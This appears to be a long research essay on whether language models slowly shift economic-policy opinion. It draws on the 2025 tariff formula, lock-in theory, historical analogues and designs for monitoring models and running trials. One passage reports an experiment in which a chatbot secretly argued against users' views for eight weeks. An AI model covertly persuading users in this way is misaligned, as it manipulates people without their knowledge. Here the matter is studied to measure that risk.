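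Public officials' use of language models is well documented. *GovChat* used public records requests to collect 3,216 conversations that officials in 15 American states, cities and other local jurisdictions had with chatbots between 2023 and 2026. In 651 of them, about a fifth, officials used the chatbot for policy analysis. Another 508 were about contracting, and 319 were about communicating with the public. The conversations show what officials asked for, but determining whether an answer changed a decision would also require knowing what the official would have done without it.

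The US government plans to use Google's Gemini to write supporting text for new federal rules, according to a Transportation Department lawyer quoted by ProPublica and cited in Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* Supporting text sets out the reasons for a rule, so a model that leaned toward or against deregulation could make one set of reasons easier to write.

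Less is known about Europe. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) investigated the question for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. According to humanxai (2026), a website that discusses the investigation, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thinking. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he doesn't use them as minister. These statements could both be true if he regards this as private use, but then it wouldn't be listed in official registers of AI tools.

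Röttger and colleagues cite research that found AI-written text in parliamentary speeches, major news outlets and academic papers. Universities increasingly encourage students to use AI, and an economics student who learned from a model how rent caps work might go on to advise governments for decades. This research doesn't show that models have changed what economists or economics students believe about policy.

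Professional drafts also face scrutiny that a private answer doesn't. A colleague may question the reasoning, and an editor may ask for the other side. Once the text is public, opponents can reply to its argument. The model's influence could still go unnoticed, because readers of a briefing rarely know which sentences came from a model.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

The best-known case of suspected chatbot influence on economic policy is the "reciprocal" tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explains that two of the Greek letters in the official formula multiplied to 1, which left only the US trade deficit with a country divided by US imports from it. The government then halved the result and set a minimum of 10 percent. If a country sold the United States $10 billion of goods and bought $4 billion, the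 deficit was $6 billion, or 60 percent of imports, and the tariff was 30 percent.

Users of X soon noticed that chatbots suggested much the same calculation as Trump's tariff formula. Roberts (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, cites a report by The Verge that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of it when asked for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits and put the country on "an even playing field". The Verge largely reproduced these results in its own tests. Roberts called the use of AI the best guess so far about where the formula came from.

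The guess was never confirmed. None of these reports produced a chat log, a document or a witness to show that an official had asked a chatbot. People wrote these prompts after the announcement, when they already knew which answer they were looking for, and the prompts steered the chatbots toward it. Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations*, for example, asked ChatGPT how to pick tariff rates that would even the playing field "with respect to the trade deficit", and requested a specific calculation. A prompt like that will probably produce a formula based on trade deficits.

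There is better evidence that a person proposed the formula. According to The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025), aides from several agencies had prepared more sophisticated options, and Trump personally chose the simple one. The newspaper couldn't establish who had suggested it, but noted that it resembled a method trade adviser Peter Navarro published during Trump's first term. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reported that Navarro had urged Trump to adopt either a 25 percent tax on all imports or a formula based on trade deficits.

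Officials didn't settle where the formula came from. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) recounts that the White House credited the Council of Economic Advisers, but the council's chairman, Stephen Miran, said "someone else in the administration" had suggested it. Another adviser pointed to the trade representative's office.

The chatbots and the government could also have arrived at the same formula independently. Gizmodo's *Did Trump Use ChatGPT to Determine Disastrous New Tariffs?* points out that chatbots imitate what they often see online. If dividing deficits by imports was already a familiar shortcut, a chatbot could have learned it from the same kind of writing that influenced the officials.

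Even a proven link would be a poor example of gradual, unnoticed influence, because economists mocked the formula within days and share prices fell. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that an error had made the tariffs up to four times too large, and a co-author of the study that the government had cited agreed. When Axios asked ChatGPT, it supplied the formula but also warned that such tariffs would probably cause inefficiency and retaliation and harm the country's own economy.

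Informal tests suggest that chatbots from four companies will give similar answers to the same policy question. If officials in 30 countries asked these chatbots how to respond to a trade deficit, they might all start from the same calculation without having spoken to each other.

### When models learn from what models wrote

People increasingly publish text that models helped to write, so a lean in today's models could reach later ones through their training text.

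Experiments support the separate steps. Models change the opinions that posts express, as the minimum wage edits show. Model-written text can change the lean of a model that learns from it, as the Grokipedia experiment showed. But no one seems to have traced a lean on economic policy from one commercial model, through its users' writing, into the next model.

The less human-written text remains, the more the lean could grow. Suppose a share *s* of the next model's training text on rents has passed through the current model, which shifts each text by *b*, while the rest stays as people wrote it. If developers repeat this over many generations of models, the additional lean approaches *sb* / (1 − *s*). With *b* at 0.02, it would be 0.005 if a fifth of the text had passed through a model, 0.02 if half had, and 0.18 if nine-tenths had. Developers could remove some of the lean during each model's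 post-training.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that filtering out model-written text wouldn't solve the problem, because models may influence people before they write anything. For example, a tenant who has adopted a chatbot's explanation of high rents will repeat it in her own words, and a developer will count her post as human-written. According to the paper, the extent of this influence depends on measurable conditions, such as how few companies supply the models, how similar their answers are, and how often people act on the advice. The paper doesn't measure the loop itself, and it describes the long-run consequences as unknown.

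In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically how such a loop could trap a society in a false belief. For example, many people might be trying to estimate how much a rent cap reduces building. In every round, each person gets new but imperfect evidence and tells a language model what she believes. The model pools these beliefs and reports the result. She treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion, so she counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. The model then learns from her increased confidence.

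Whether people settle on a false belief depends on the product of three numbers: how many people there are, how much weight the language model gives each person's beliefs, and how much weight each person gives the model's. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, they settle on a false belief and new evidence can't correct them. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are above 0.1, where 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own.

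The language model in this theory has no bias of its own. The false belief presumably depends on chance errors in the early evidence, so a society could end up wrong in either direction. The theory also assumes that people never talk to each other and never realise that the model's answers reflect their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, which makes the threshold harder to reach than it looks. They also mention that fact-checking and abilities that models gain from sources other than people work against lock-in.

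In one set of simulations, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played members of the public and consulted another copy that played an expert. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, the group's views ended up close to one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the expert, and language models playing people may be much easier to persuade than real people.

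The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from a site offering access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over about a year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version, as one would expect if new versions had learned from users and then narrowed users' ideas further. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures indicated less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

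The researchers concede that something else might have changed on those dates, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. Their measure also captures which ideas people bring up, not what they think of them, so a thousand users could all mention rent caps and still disagree about them. And the study doesn't show that the newer versions had learned from people whose views the older ones had changed.

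Variety can also shrink more simply, through model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose the rarer parts of what people write. For economic policy, that might mean fewer mentions of land value taxes or job guarantees. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argue that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human-written text and adding model-written text to it. That would preserve unusual ideas, though it wouldn't by itself remove a lean toward particular policies.

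A model's answers could feed into later answers much faster through web search than through training, because a chatbot can read a page on the day someone publishes it. Suppose a reporter, a letting agent and a council officer each ask a model why rents are rising, and each puts the answer on a website. A tenant's chatbot might then find and cite all three pages. If she checked them, three people would appear to have reached the same conclusion separately. This is so far only an argument, and measuring the effect would require knowing which pages on rents a model helped to write.

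## What have other slow influences done to economic opinion?

No experiment seems to have followed chatbot users for years, but researchers have studied other slow influences, including a school curriculum in China, an economics course for American judges, and cable news. In each case, some people were exposed more or earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with their opinions. Researchers could therefore separate the effect of the influence from everything else that was changing at the time.

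### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China's government replaced the textbooks for Politics, a compulsory high school subject, and said openly that it wanted to shape students' beliefs. The old books used the term "market economy" 208 times, and the new ones used it 67 times. The new books also added a warning that markets left alone cause waste, instability and wider income gaps, and a passage praising state-owned enterprises as the backbone of the economy.

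Provinces switched textbooks in different years, always starting with students entering high school, so two students from the same province, a year apart, could learn from different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this timing in a survey of nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They measured how opinion changed between year groups when a province switched, and subtracted the change between the same year groups in provinces that did not switch that year. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between provinces and nationwide changes between year groups. The results could still be wrong if something else had changed in the same provinces for the same year groups, but opinions were not already drifting before the switch, and adjusting for school spending made almost no difference.

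Only one survey question concerned markets. Students chose between three statements: that a market economy is preferable to any other system, that a planned economy is sometimes preferable, or that it makes no difference to people like them. The new curriculum lowered the share who picked the market economy by 8.7 percentage points, from roughly 36 to 27 percent. It therefore changed the answer of about a quarter of the students who would otherwise have picked the market economy.

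That is about 0.19 SD, close to the effect of writing one short post with a slanted assistant in the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. But those participants answered within minutes, while the Chinese students answered up to about four years after leaving school. The effect was no weaker among students who had been away from school longest.

The market result is less solid than the paper's summary suggests. Its margin of error is about 8 points. After Cantoni and colleagues accounted for similarities among students from the same province, chance alone would have produced a result this large about 7 times in 100. The effect was 20.9 points among students who had specialised in the humanities but only 3.6 among those who had specialised in science, which could easily be chance. The humanities students faced a much more important exam on the material and may have absorbed more of it.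 Or students who were sympathetic to the new books may have done better in that exam and so won more places at the university. The second explanation is less likely to apply to the science students, who showed the smaller effect.

Students might also have been repeating what they had learned to write in exams, but those who had studied the new books were about 5 points less likely to have ever invested in shares, which counts against this. The government did not get everything it wanted. Attitudes to environmental protection moved slightly against its aims, though the change could have been due to chance.

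Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, re-analysed part of the survey with a method better suited to reforms introduced in stages. Their results support the original finding that the new books increased trust in government, and their estimates of the effect are generally larger than the original ones. They do not report results for the question about markets, so that finding still lacks a similar check.

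### An economics course for judges

In 1976, Henry Manne, a leader of the movement to apply economics to law, started a two-week economics course for US federal judges. Business foundations and corporations paid for much of it, including the judges' stay at a beachside hotel. The lecturers ranged from Milton Friedman to Paul Samuelson, but one regular instructor recalled that the organisers kept liberal economists to topics where they could do little harm. By 1990, about 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

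In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) found that judges who had taken the course used more economics language in their opinions, ruled more often against regulatory agencies, including those that enforce labour and environmental law, and imposed harsher criminal sentences. Appeals court rulings set precedents that other judges have to follow, so the teaching changed economic policy itself.

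Judges chose whether to attend, so differences between those who did and those who didn't would partly reflect who signs up for economics courses. Ash and colleagues instead compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, relative to those of judges in the same court and year who attended at another time. The course was usually oversubscribed and admitted judges in order of application, so the exact year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course were not simply getting different cases.

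The size of the course's effect is harder to establish. A draft quoted in Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018) estimated that the course raised the chance of a prison sentence by 2 percentage points and sentence length by 7 percent. The draft also made the far bolder claim that the course accounted for 28 to 42 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism.

The published abstract omits some claims from earlier versions. In a working paper, Ash and colleagues also reported more conservative decisions in economic cases generally and more lenient rulings on monopolies. In 2017, they had reported that judges who merely sat alongside course graduates began to use more economics language. That would be an example of amplification among people who make policy, but it should carry little weight unless the final analysis supports it.

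How long the effect lasted is unknown. The comparison group is judges who took the course at other times, and once they have all taken it, nobody is left to compare with. Ash and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as short-run effects.

When they included judges who never attended, the results on labour and environmental cases and on sentencing remained, but the effect on language disappeared. They suggest that these judges were learning economics faster, from other sources. It is hard to trace an idea to any one source when it is already spreading through a profession.

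### Cable news and local budgets

The conservative channel Fox News and the liberal channel MSNBC both launched in 1996. Local cable companies gave them whatever channel numbers were convenient, so Fox might be in the low 20s in one place and near 100 in another. Many viewers start at channel 1 and click upward until something interests them, so a channel with a low number gets more viewers. People in two otherwise similar counties could therefore watch different amounts of Fox for a reason unrelated to their politics.

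*How Cable News Reshaped Local Government* (Ash and Galletta, 2023) uses these channel numbers to estimate how viewing affected local budgets. More exposure to Fox reduced local governments' revenue and spending. This is surprising because the channels cover national politics, and their presenters rarely discuss a particular county's property tax.

In a 2019 draft covering 2,334 counties, Galletta and Ash estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in Fox's advantage over MSNBC lowered revenue by 1.4 percent and spending by 0.7 percent. By the same estimate, if a tenth of Fox's viewers had switched to MSNBC, revenue would have been 2.7 percent higher, or about $103 per person a year. Property taxes accounted for most of the effect on revenue, and public hospitals for most of the effect on spending. Past budgets and Republican votes did not predict the channel numbers, which supports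 the idea that the numbers were close to accidental.

The explanation changed between versions. The draft found no effect on which party won mayoral elections and concluded that voters' preferences had moved. In Texas referendums, for example, places with more exposure to Fox were more supportive of fiscally conservative positions. The published version reports that Fox also helped local Republicans win and changed what candidates campaigned on. The difference matters for consensus, since a county may cut taxes because its residents have come to want lower taxes or because a party that already planned to cut them won a close election for other reasons.

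Other researchers had already found that Fox increased the Republican share of the presidential vote, some using channel numbers and some using the dates when Fox reached each town. The draft's budget results were also similar when based on arrival dates. But the budget finding appears to rest on one team's work. It also covers only continuing exposure, with viewing data from about a decade after the launch, so it doesn't show whether taxes would recover if people stopped watching.

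### How Britain gave up Keynesian policy

A fall of about 1 percent in local revenue, or a shift of 9 students in 100, is much smaller than a change in what a country takes for granted. The best-known account of such a change in economic policy is *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), by the political scientist Peter Hall.

For about three decades after the Second World War, British governments of both parties followed Keynesian ideas. They saw it as their job to keep unemployment low by spending more or taxing less when the economy was weak. By the early 1980s, the government's main aim was low inflation, which it tried to achieve by limiting the growth of the money supply, as monetarists recommended.

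Peter Hall distinguishes between adjusting a policy and changing its purpose. Treasury officials adjusted policy all the time, by setting a new tax rate or inventing a new way to control spending, without needing a public debate. The change of purpose came mostly from politicians and people outside government.

Britain's shift away from Keynesian economics began with visible policy failures. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian officials had not expected and could not easily explain. Inflation passed 25 percent in 1975. Governments tried wage limits and other improvised measures, and the Treasury and its advisers lost some authority each time one failed.

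Financial journalists then explained monetarist ideas to a wide audience in the newspapers, while think tanks and analysts in the City of London supplied research and commentary. The Conservatives, in opposition from 1974, took up monetarism as an alternative to Labour's record, and Margaret Thatcher won the 1979 election. The dispute continued, and in 1981 a group of 364 economists signed a public statement opposing the government's approach. Anyone who read a newspaper could learn that economists disagreed and roughly why.

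This shift was therefore widely noticed, and it also lasted. The government gave up strict money supply targets during the 1980s but continued to prioritize controlling inflation, as did Labour after returning to power in 1997.

Peter Hall's account covers one country and has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the press from that of the inflation. It also doesn't rule out a slower influence beneath the open debate. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, had been promoting market-oriented ideas since the 1950s, long before the crisis gave politicians a reason to want them. A gradual influence may do little to change the prevailing view while policy seems to be working, but help determine which alternative people find credible when policy fails. Language models could have this kind of effect by making one explanation of high rents or public debt familiar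 before a crisis. This is speculation, and an experiment lasting a few months would not detect such an effect.

### How language models compare

These cases are good evidence that slow exposure can change economic opinion. Whether language models would have similar effects depends on how closely their influence resembles the influences in these cases.

| | Chinese textbooks | Judges' course | Cable news | British debate | Language models |
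|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Nearly all high school students | Almost half of federal judges | Regular viewers | The whole country | About half of US adults, though few use them habitually for news |
| Repetition | A school course with an exam | Two weeks, full time | Daily for some viewers | Years of coverage | Whenever someone asks |
| Sources | One | One institute, several lecturers | Rival channels | Many rivals | A few companies |
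| Visibility of the source's aims | High | Fairly high | High | High | Low |
| Can people answer back? | Hardly | Yes | No, but they can switch channel | Yes, in public | Yes, in private |

Only about 860 federal judges served at a time, so an influence can change policy without reaching many people. The closest equivalent for language models is use by officials and their advisers.

These cases probably differ most from language models in how much repeated exposure people get. The students spent months with their textbooks and had to pass an exam on them, and the judges did two weeks of lectures and reading. A tenant who asks a chatbot why her rent went up reads a few paragraphs, and most of the effect of even a persuasive chatbot conversation seems to fade within a month. Cable news is a closer match because people watch it by choice and at irregular intervals, but a regular viewer may still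 see more political argument in a week than most chatbot users see from a chatbot in a year.

Almost all Chinese students got the same textbooks, while American viewers could choose between channels that pulled in opposite directions. In the 2019 draft, MSNBC raised local budgets and Fox lowered them, so the effects would largely have cancelled out where people watched both equally. But rival sources are not always independent. Widmer, Galletta and Ash (2020) found in *Media Slant is Contagious* that cable channels' messaging influenced what local newspapers published, so a reader could meet the same slant in two places and take the second as confirmation.

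Language models fall somewhere between textbooks and cable news. They come from competing companies, but their answers in Gürdal and Torul's tests were so alike that asking several chatbots may be more like reading several copies of one textbook than watching different news channels. If the companies' models keep moving apart politically, cable news will become the better comparison.

An influence can evidently change the opinions of people who know its source and could guess its direction. Nobody hid the source in any of these cases. Chinese students knew that the state had written their textbooks, and years later about 94 percent could still pick out the cover of the one they had used. The Washington Post reported in 1980 that large corporations were paying for the judges' course. Fox's politics were also well known.

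None of the three studies compared an open influence with a concealed one, or asked people whether they had noticed their views changing. The cases therefore provide no evidence that people would fail to notice the influence, which is the part of the claim that makes language models distinctive. A hidden lean might be more effective because people don't resist it. It might also be less effective, because a lean that is hard to see is usually weak, and the textbooks, at least, were not subtle.

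A chatbot user can object to an explanation and get an immediate reply, whereas a Chinese student who argued with the textbook risked losing marks, and a cable viewer can't get a reply from the program. Being able to object may help users find the weak points in an explanation, but it isn't clear that it protects them from being swayed, since models told to persuade were more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

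When British economists attacked monetarism in 1981, ministers had to respond, and other people could judge the response. A tenant who objects to a chatbot's account of rent caps does so in private. She might even get it to agree that the account is one-sided, but unless the developer later trains on that conversation, the next tenant who asks will get the original account.

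## What evidence would show that it is happening?

If support for rent caps fell from 55 to 50 percent over three years while chatbot use doubled, that wouldn't show that language models caused the fall. Rents may have eased, a party may have turned against caps, or one city's cap may have gone badly and received heavy news coverage. Comparing economic opinion before and after ChatGPT's release wouldn't isolate the effect of language models either. US inflation peaked at about 9 percent in June 2022, five months before the release, so the comparison would also pick up people's reactions to the sharpest price rises in four decades.

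Steady polls wouldn't rule out an influence either. If chatbots lowered support for rent caps by two points while a jump in rents raised it by two, pollsters would see no change. To distinguish a cancelled influence from no influence, researchers need to know what answers models were giving about rents at the time, who was asking, and what the same people believed before and after.

### What the models said

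Metaxa and Engler explained in August 2026 why nobody can reconstruct old answers. An AI summary disappears when the user closes the search page, and so does a ChatGPT conversation if she isn't logged in. Running the same model again doesn't help much, because the original answer also depended on the system prompt, the safety filters, the web pages the chatbot found and the information it had stored about her. Companies can change several of these without announcing it. Metaxa and Engler therefore call for longitudinal monitoring, which means asking models the same questions at regular intervals and saving the answers.

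Metaxa's team has built such a system, AI Watchman. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes its first summer. Every two weeks, the system prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and counted the refusals.

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's didn't rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20 percent as Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion pills. According to Metaxa and Engler, the rate had returned to normal a week later. OpenAI had not announced either change.

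Both jumps involved only a few pages (two for abortion), and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some prompts 100 times with GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen. It refused outright to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and dodged the request the other 12 times, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. A single run per page can therefore miss refusals, and Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times.

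AI Watchman counts refusals, but language models nearly always answer questions about topics like rent. To track whether models favor one side on economic policy, researchers would have to save the full answers.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) saved whole answers in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. From July to November 2024, they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day. They found some gradual drift and some sudden shifts, which were often mild but persisted. A shift in GPT-4o's answers in early October matched a known update. Several Claude and GPT models also shifted together on 3 September, without a known update to explain it. Two rival companies probably didn't change their models on the same day. The researchers' queries to a third company, Perplexity, switched to a different model on that date, so the cause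 may lie in the researchers' own software. Anyone who monitors models therefore also needs to log changes to the monitoring system.

Monitoring one subject needn't cost much. Cen and colleagues made about 2.5 million requests to OpenAI's models for roughly $17,200, or 0.7 cents each. At that price, a team could ask five models 200 questions about rents, wages, tariffs and public debt, 20 times each, every week, and collect about a million answers a year for about $7,000. Longer answers with web search would cost more. Metaxa and Engler call cost the most immediate barrier, but they are referring to monitoring many subjects, languages and devices.

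It is harder to record what users see. Cen and colleagues used the access that companies sell to programmers, because the chatbot apps limited the number of questions and adapted to past conversations. The Princeton team avoided this problem by working through volunteers' own accounts, but its second round shows how quickly a record can go out of date. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that the team repeated its audit with 167 users about a week after the midterms. ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576. The share of its answers to requests for voting advice that cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, fell from 78 percent before the election to zero afterwards. The researchers had put the questions into the past tense, so the change could come from the new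 wording, the election being over, or something OpenAI altered.

### Who asked, and what they believed

Records of conversations seldom show what people think. In the largest of the three collections that Zu studied, users expressed a political position in only 8 percent of political conversations. A tenant who asks why her rent is so high, for example, doesn't mention her opinion of rent caps. To learn whether her opinion changed, researchers would have to ask her separately before and after the conversation.

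Zu's data also show how easily someone could mistake the effect of news for the effect of a chatbot. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political messages from American users became more opinionated, emotional and extreme. Messages from other countries didn't. Without that comparison, the change might have looked like the result of talking to ChatGPT.

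In their August 2026 review, *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues assess methods for studying long-term effects. Field data, such as conversation logs and diaries, record what people do when nobody has set them a task, across many subjects and over long periods. These data can show that heavy use and a change of opinion went together, but not that one caused the other, since outside events may affect both. Companies hold most of the logs, so some researchers now ask people to donate their chat histories. To study opinions on economic policy, 5,000 volunteers could donate theirs and answer the same ten questions about rents, wages, trade and debt every three months.

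Mitchell and colleagues also discuss simulations in which language models play the users. These avoid exposing real people to harm, but most cover only a few sessions, and they become less realistic over longer periods. They would be a poor way to find out whether real tenants change their minds.

### Assigning people at random

Random assignment would separate the effect of a chatbot's lean from the effects of prices, parties and news, which affect every group alike. Researchers could give several thousand people a free chatbot for a year. A random half would get the standard model, and the rest would get the same model with a system prompt that requires equal space for market-oriented and intervention-oriented explanations, in random order. If the two groups differed on rent caps at the end, the model's lean would be the likely cause. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would not separate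 the effect of that lean from the effect of everything else people learn from the chatbot.

Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the minimum wage experiments, has come closest to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

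A chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade had about a tenth as much effect over eight weeks as one open argument had in a single sitting, perhaps because the subject rarely came up. This is the best evidence so far against a fast shift. Kalla concludes that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone to argue about policy.

The trial is less informative about slow shifts. If the groups were about equal in size and people's earlier opinions predicted their later ones fairly well, the margin of error would be around 0.06 SD, so the true effect could be zero or nearly three times the estimate. If opinion change faded as in the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the chatbot kept arguing, a shift of 0.034 SD after two months would level off at roughly 0.11 SD. That would move about 4 people in 100 from one side of an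 evenly split question to the other.

Kalla's comparison also doesn't measure the effect of ordinary models' lean. People in the comparison group used a chatbot too, so any lean it had affected both groups and cancelled out.

Longer trials are feasible. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used quizzes as an incentive for young Americans to follow particular creators from August 2024, and measured their views shortly before the election and again in January 2025. Those assigned to progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy. Another group followed non-political creators, which helped separate the effect of the politics from the effect of spending more time online. A chatbot trial could similarly reward people for asking a particular model their questions about housing and money.

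The main flaw in long trials is that some participants don't stick to their assignment. Some never open the chatbot they were given, and some people in the comparison group use a different one. Mitchell and colleagues add that participants drop out, and that people may behave differently when they know someone is logging their conversations.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning four chances in five of detecting an effect that is really there. They also accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. To detect an effect of *d* standard deviations, each of two equal groups then needs about

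*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Detecting 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people per group. An effect of 0.02 SD is five times smaller, so it takes 25 times as many people, or about 39,200 per group.

A trial needs fewer participants if it also asks people for their opinions beforehand. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, it needs about half as many. It needs many more if people ignore their assignment. Suppose 60 percent of the group assigned to use the chatbot do so, and 20 percent of the other group use a similar one anyway. The assignment then changes the behavior of only 40 people in 100, so the difference between the groups shrinks to 40 percent of the chatbot's effect, and the trial needs more than six times as many participants.

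| Effect on someone who uses the model (SD) | People per group | With earlier opinions measured | With earlier opinions measured, but use differing by only 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 | 5,000 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 6,900 | 43,200 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 20,000 | 125,000 |

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month trial, would split 600 to 900 people into three groups of 200 to 300. Unless the analysis adjusted for participants' earlier opinions, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations or larger. Even if it found no effect, a model with an ordinary lean could still be shifting people's opinions by a tenth of that amount.

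A longer trial can use fewer participants. If a model's lean moved opinion by 0.02 SD a year and none of the shift faded, the total after five years would be 0.1 SD, and 1,570 people per group would be enough to detect it. If a fifth of the participants dropped out each year, the researchers would have to start with about 4,800 per group. That is still far fewer than the 39,200 needed to detect one year's shift, but the trial would take five years, and the model might be replaced during that time.

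An AI company could test this faster. OpenAI, for example, could remove its model's lean for one group of 40,000 users, keep it for another, and survey both. Together the groups would make up about one in 9,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in September 2025. No company seems to have published a trial like this on economic opinion.

Even a very large trial that randomizes individuals would miss opinion changes that spread from chatbot users to other people. If a tenant in the chatbot group explains the housing shortage to a flatmate in the control group, their views move together and the measured effect shrinks. To measure this spread, researchers could offer the chatbot in 100 of 200 towns, chosen at random, and poll residents in all 200 who had never used it. They would need many towns because people in the same town share a housing market and local news, which can shift their opinions together.

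### Bans, outages and updates

When researchers can't assign people to use or avoid a language model, studying a sudden change in access that users didn't choose may work nearly as well. Italy's government banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the service stayed blocked for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian software developers with French and Portuguese ones before, during and after the ban. The same method would have worked for economic opinion if pollsters had asked people in all three countries about rent caps every month.

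But *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output in Italy dropped only briefly, because users soon found ways around the block. Four weeks is also too short for a gradual influence to fade noticeably, and in early 2023 few people could have spent months getting answers about economic policy from language models.

*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used outages listed on OpenAI's status page to estimate how ChatGPT affected students' learning, since the service failed for some students while they were working and not for others. A researcher could similarly compare voters who lost access the evening before a referendum on rent caps with those who didn't. Because outages are so short, this would measure the effect of one missed answer at most, and many people would ask again later.

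Unannounced updates suit the question better, because their effects on answers can last for months. Suppose the monitoring record shows that in one week in March, ChatGPT began to put landlords' pricing power ahead of the housing shortage when explaining high rents, while Gemini's answers stayed the same. Researchers who were already surveying 10,000 users of each chatbot every month could check whether ChatGPT users became more favourable to rent caps than Gemini users from March onward. Changes in rents or the news would be unlikely to explain such a difference, because they would affect both groups.

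This method has a weakness, because a company may update its model in response to the same events that move the public. If OpenAI did change how GPT-5 handled abortion because of the Texas bill, researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the bill caused a change in opinion that week. Gemini and ChatGPT users may also react differently to the same news.

Some researchers study how political discussion changed after the launch of ChatGPT. Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, reports that it became more ideologically divided but less hostile, which suggests that opinion did not shift in one direction. However, a change around a single launch date is weak evidence, and ChatGPT launched three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, which could also have changed political discussion.

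*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) repeated its analysis at 66 placebo dates, treating each as if it were the launch date. The estimate for requests for information at the real launch fell within the range of the placebo estimates, so it gave no sign of an effect. Anyone who claims that a launch or an update shifted opinion on taxes should run the same check.

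### Comparing users with similar non-users

The cheapest design follows the same people for years and compares chatbot users with non-users. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults about AI in February, all from a standing panel, so it could ask the same people ten questions on economic policy every year. Researchers would match each chatbot user with a non-user of the same age, income, education, party and earlier opinions, and compare how much each person's opinions had changed.

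About half of the people in that survey used chatbots, which gives two groups of roughly 2,500. Comparing them could detect a difference of about 0.08 SD, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for earlier opinions, but not one of 0.02 SD.

The main problem is that people choose whether to use a chatbot. Founding a business, for example, may lead someone both to start using one and to change her view of corporate tax. Matching removes only the differences that researchers measured. Comparing users with non-users can also miss a real effect, because non-users hear chatbots' explanations from friends and newspapers. Nobody seems to have published a panel study of this kind on economic policy.

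### The pattern to look for

If language models are shifting public opinion, it should move most on the subjects where the models lean most, in the direction of the lean, and further among heavier users. It should also change when the models change. Prices, parties and news would be unlikely to produce this pattern. For example, if the accuracy gaps that Lee and colleagues measured carry over into everyday answers, heavy users' views should move more on healthcare than on trade.

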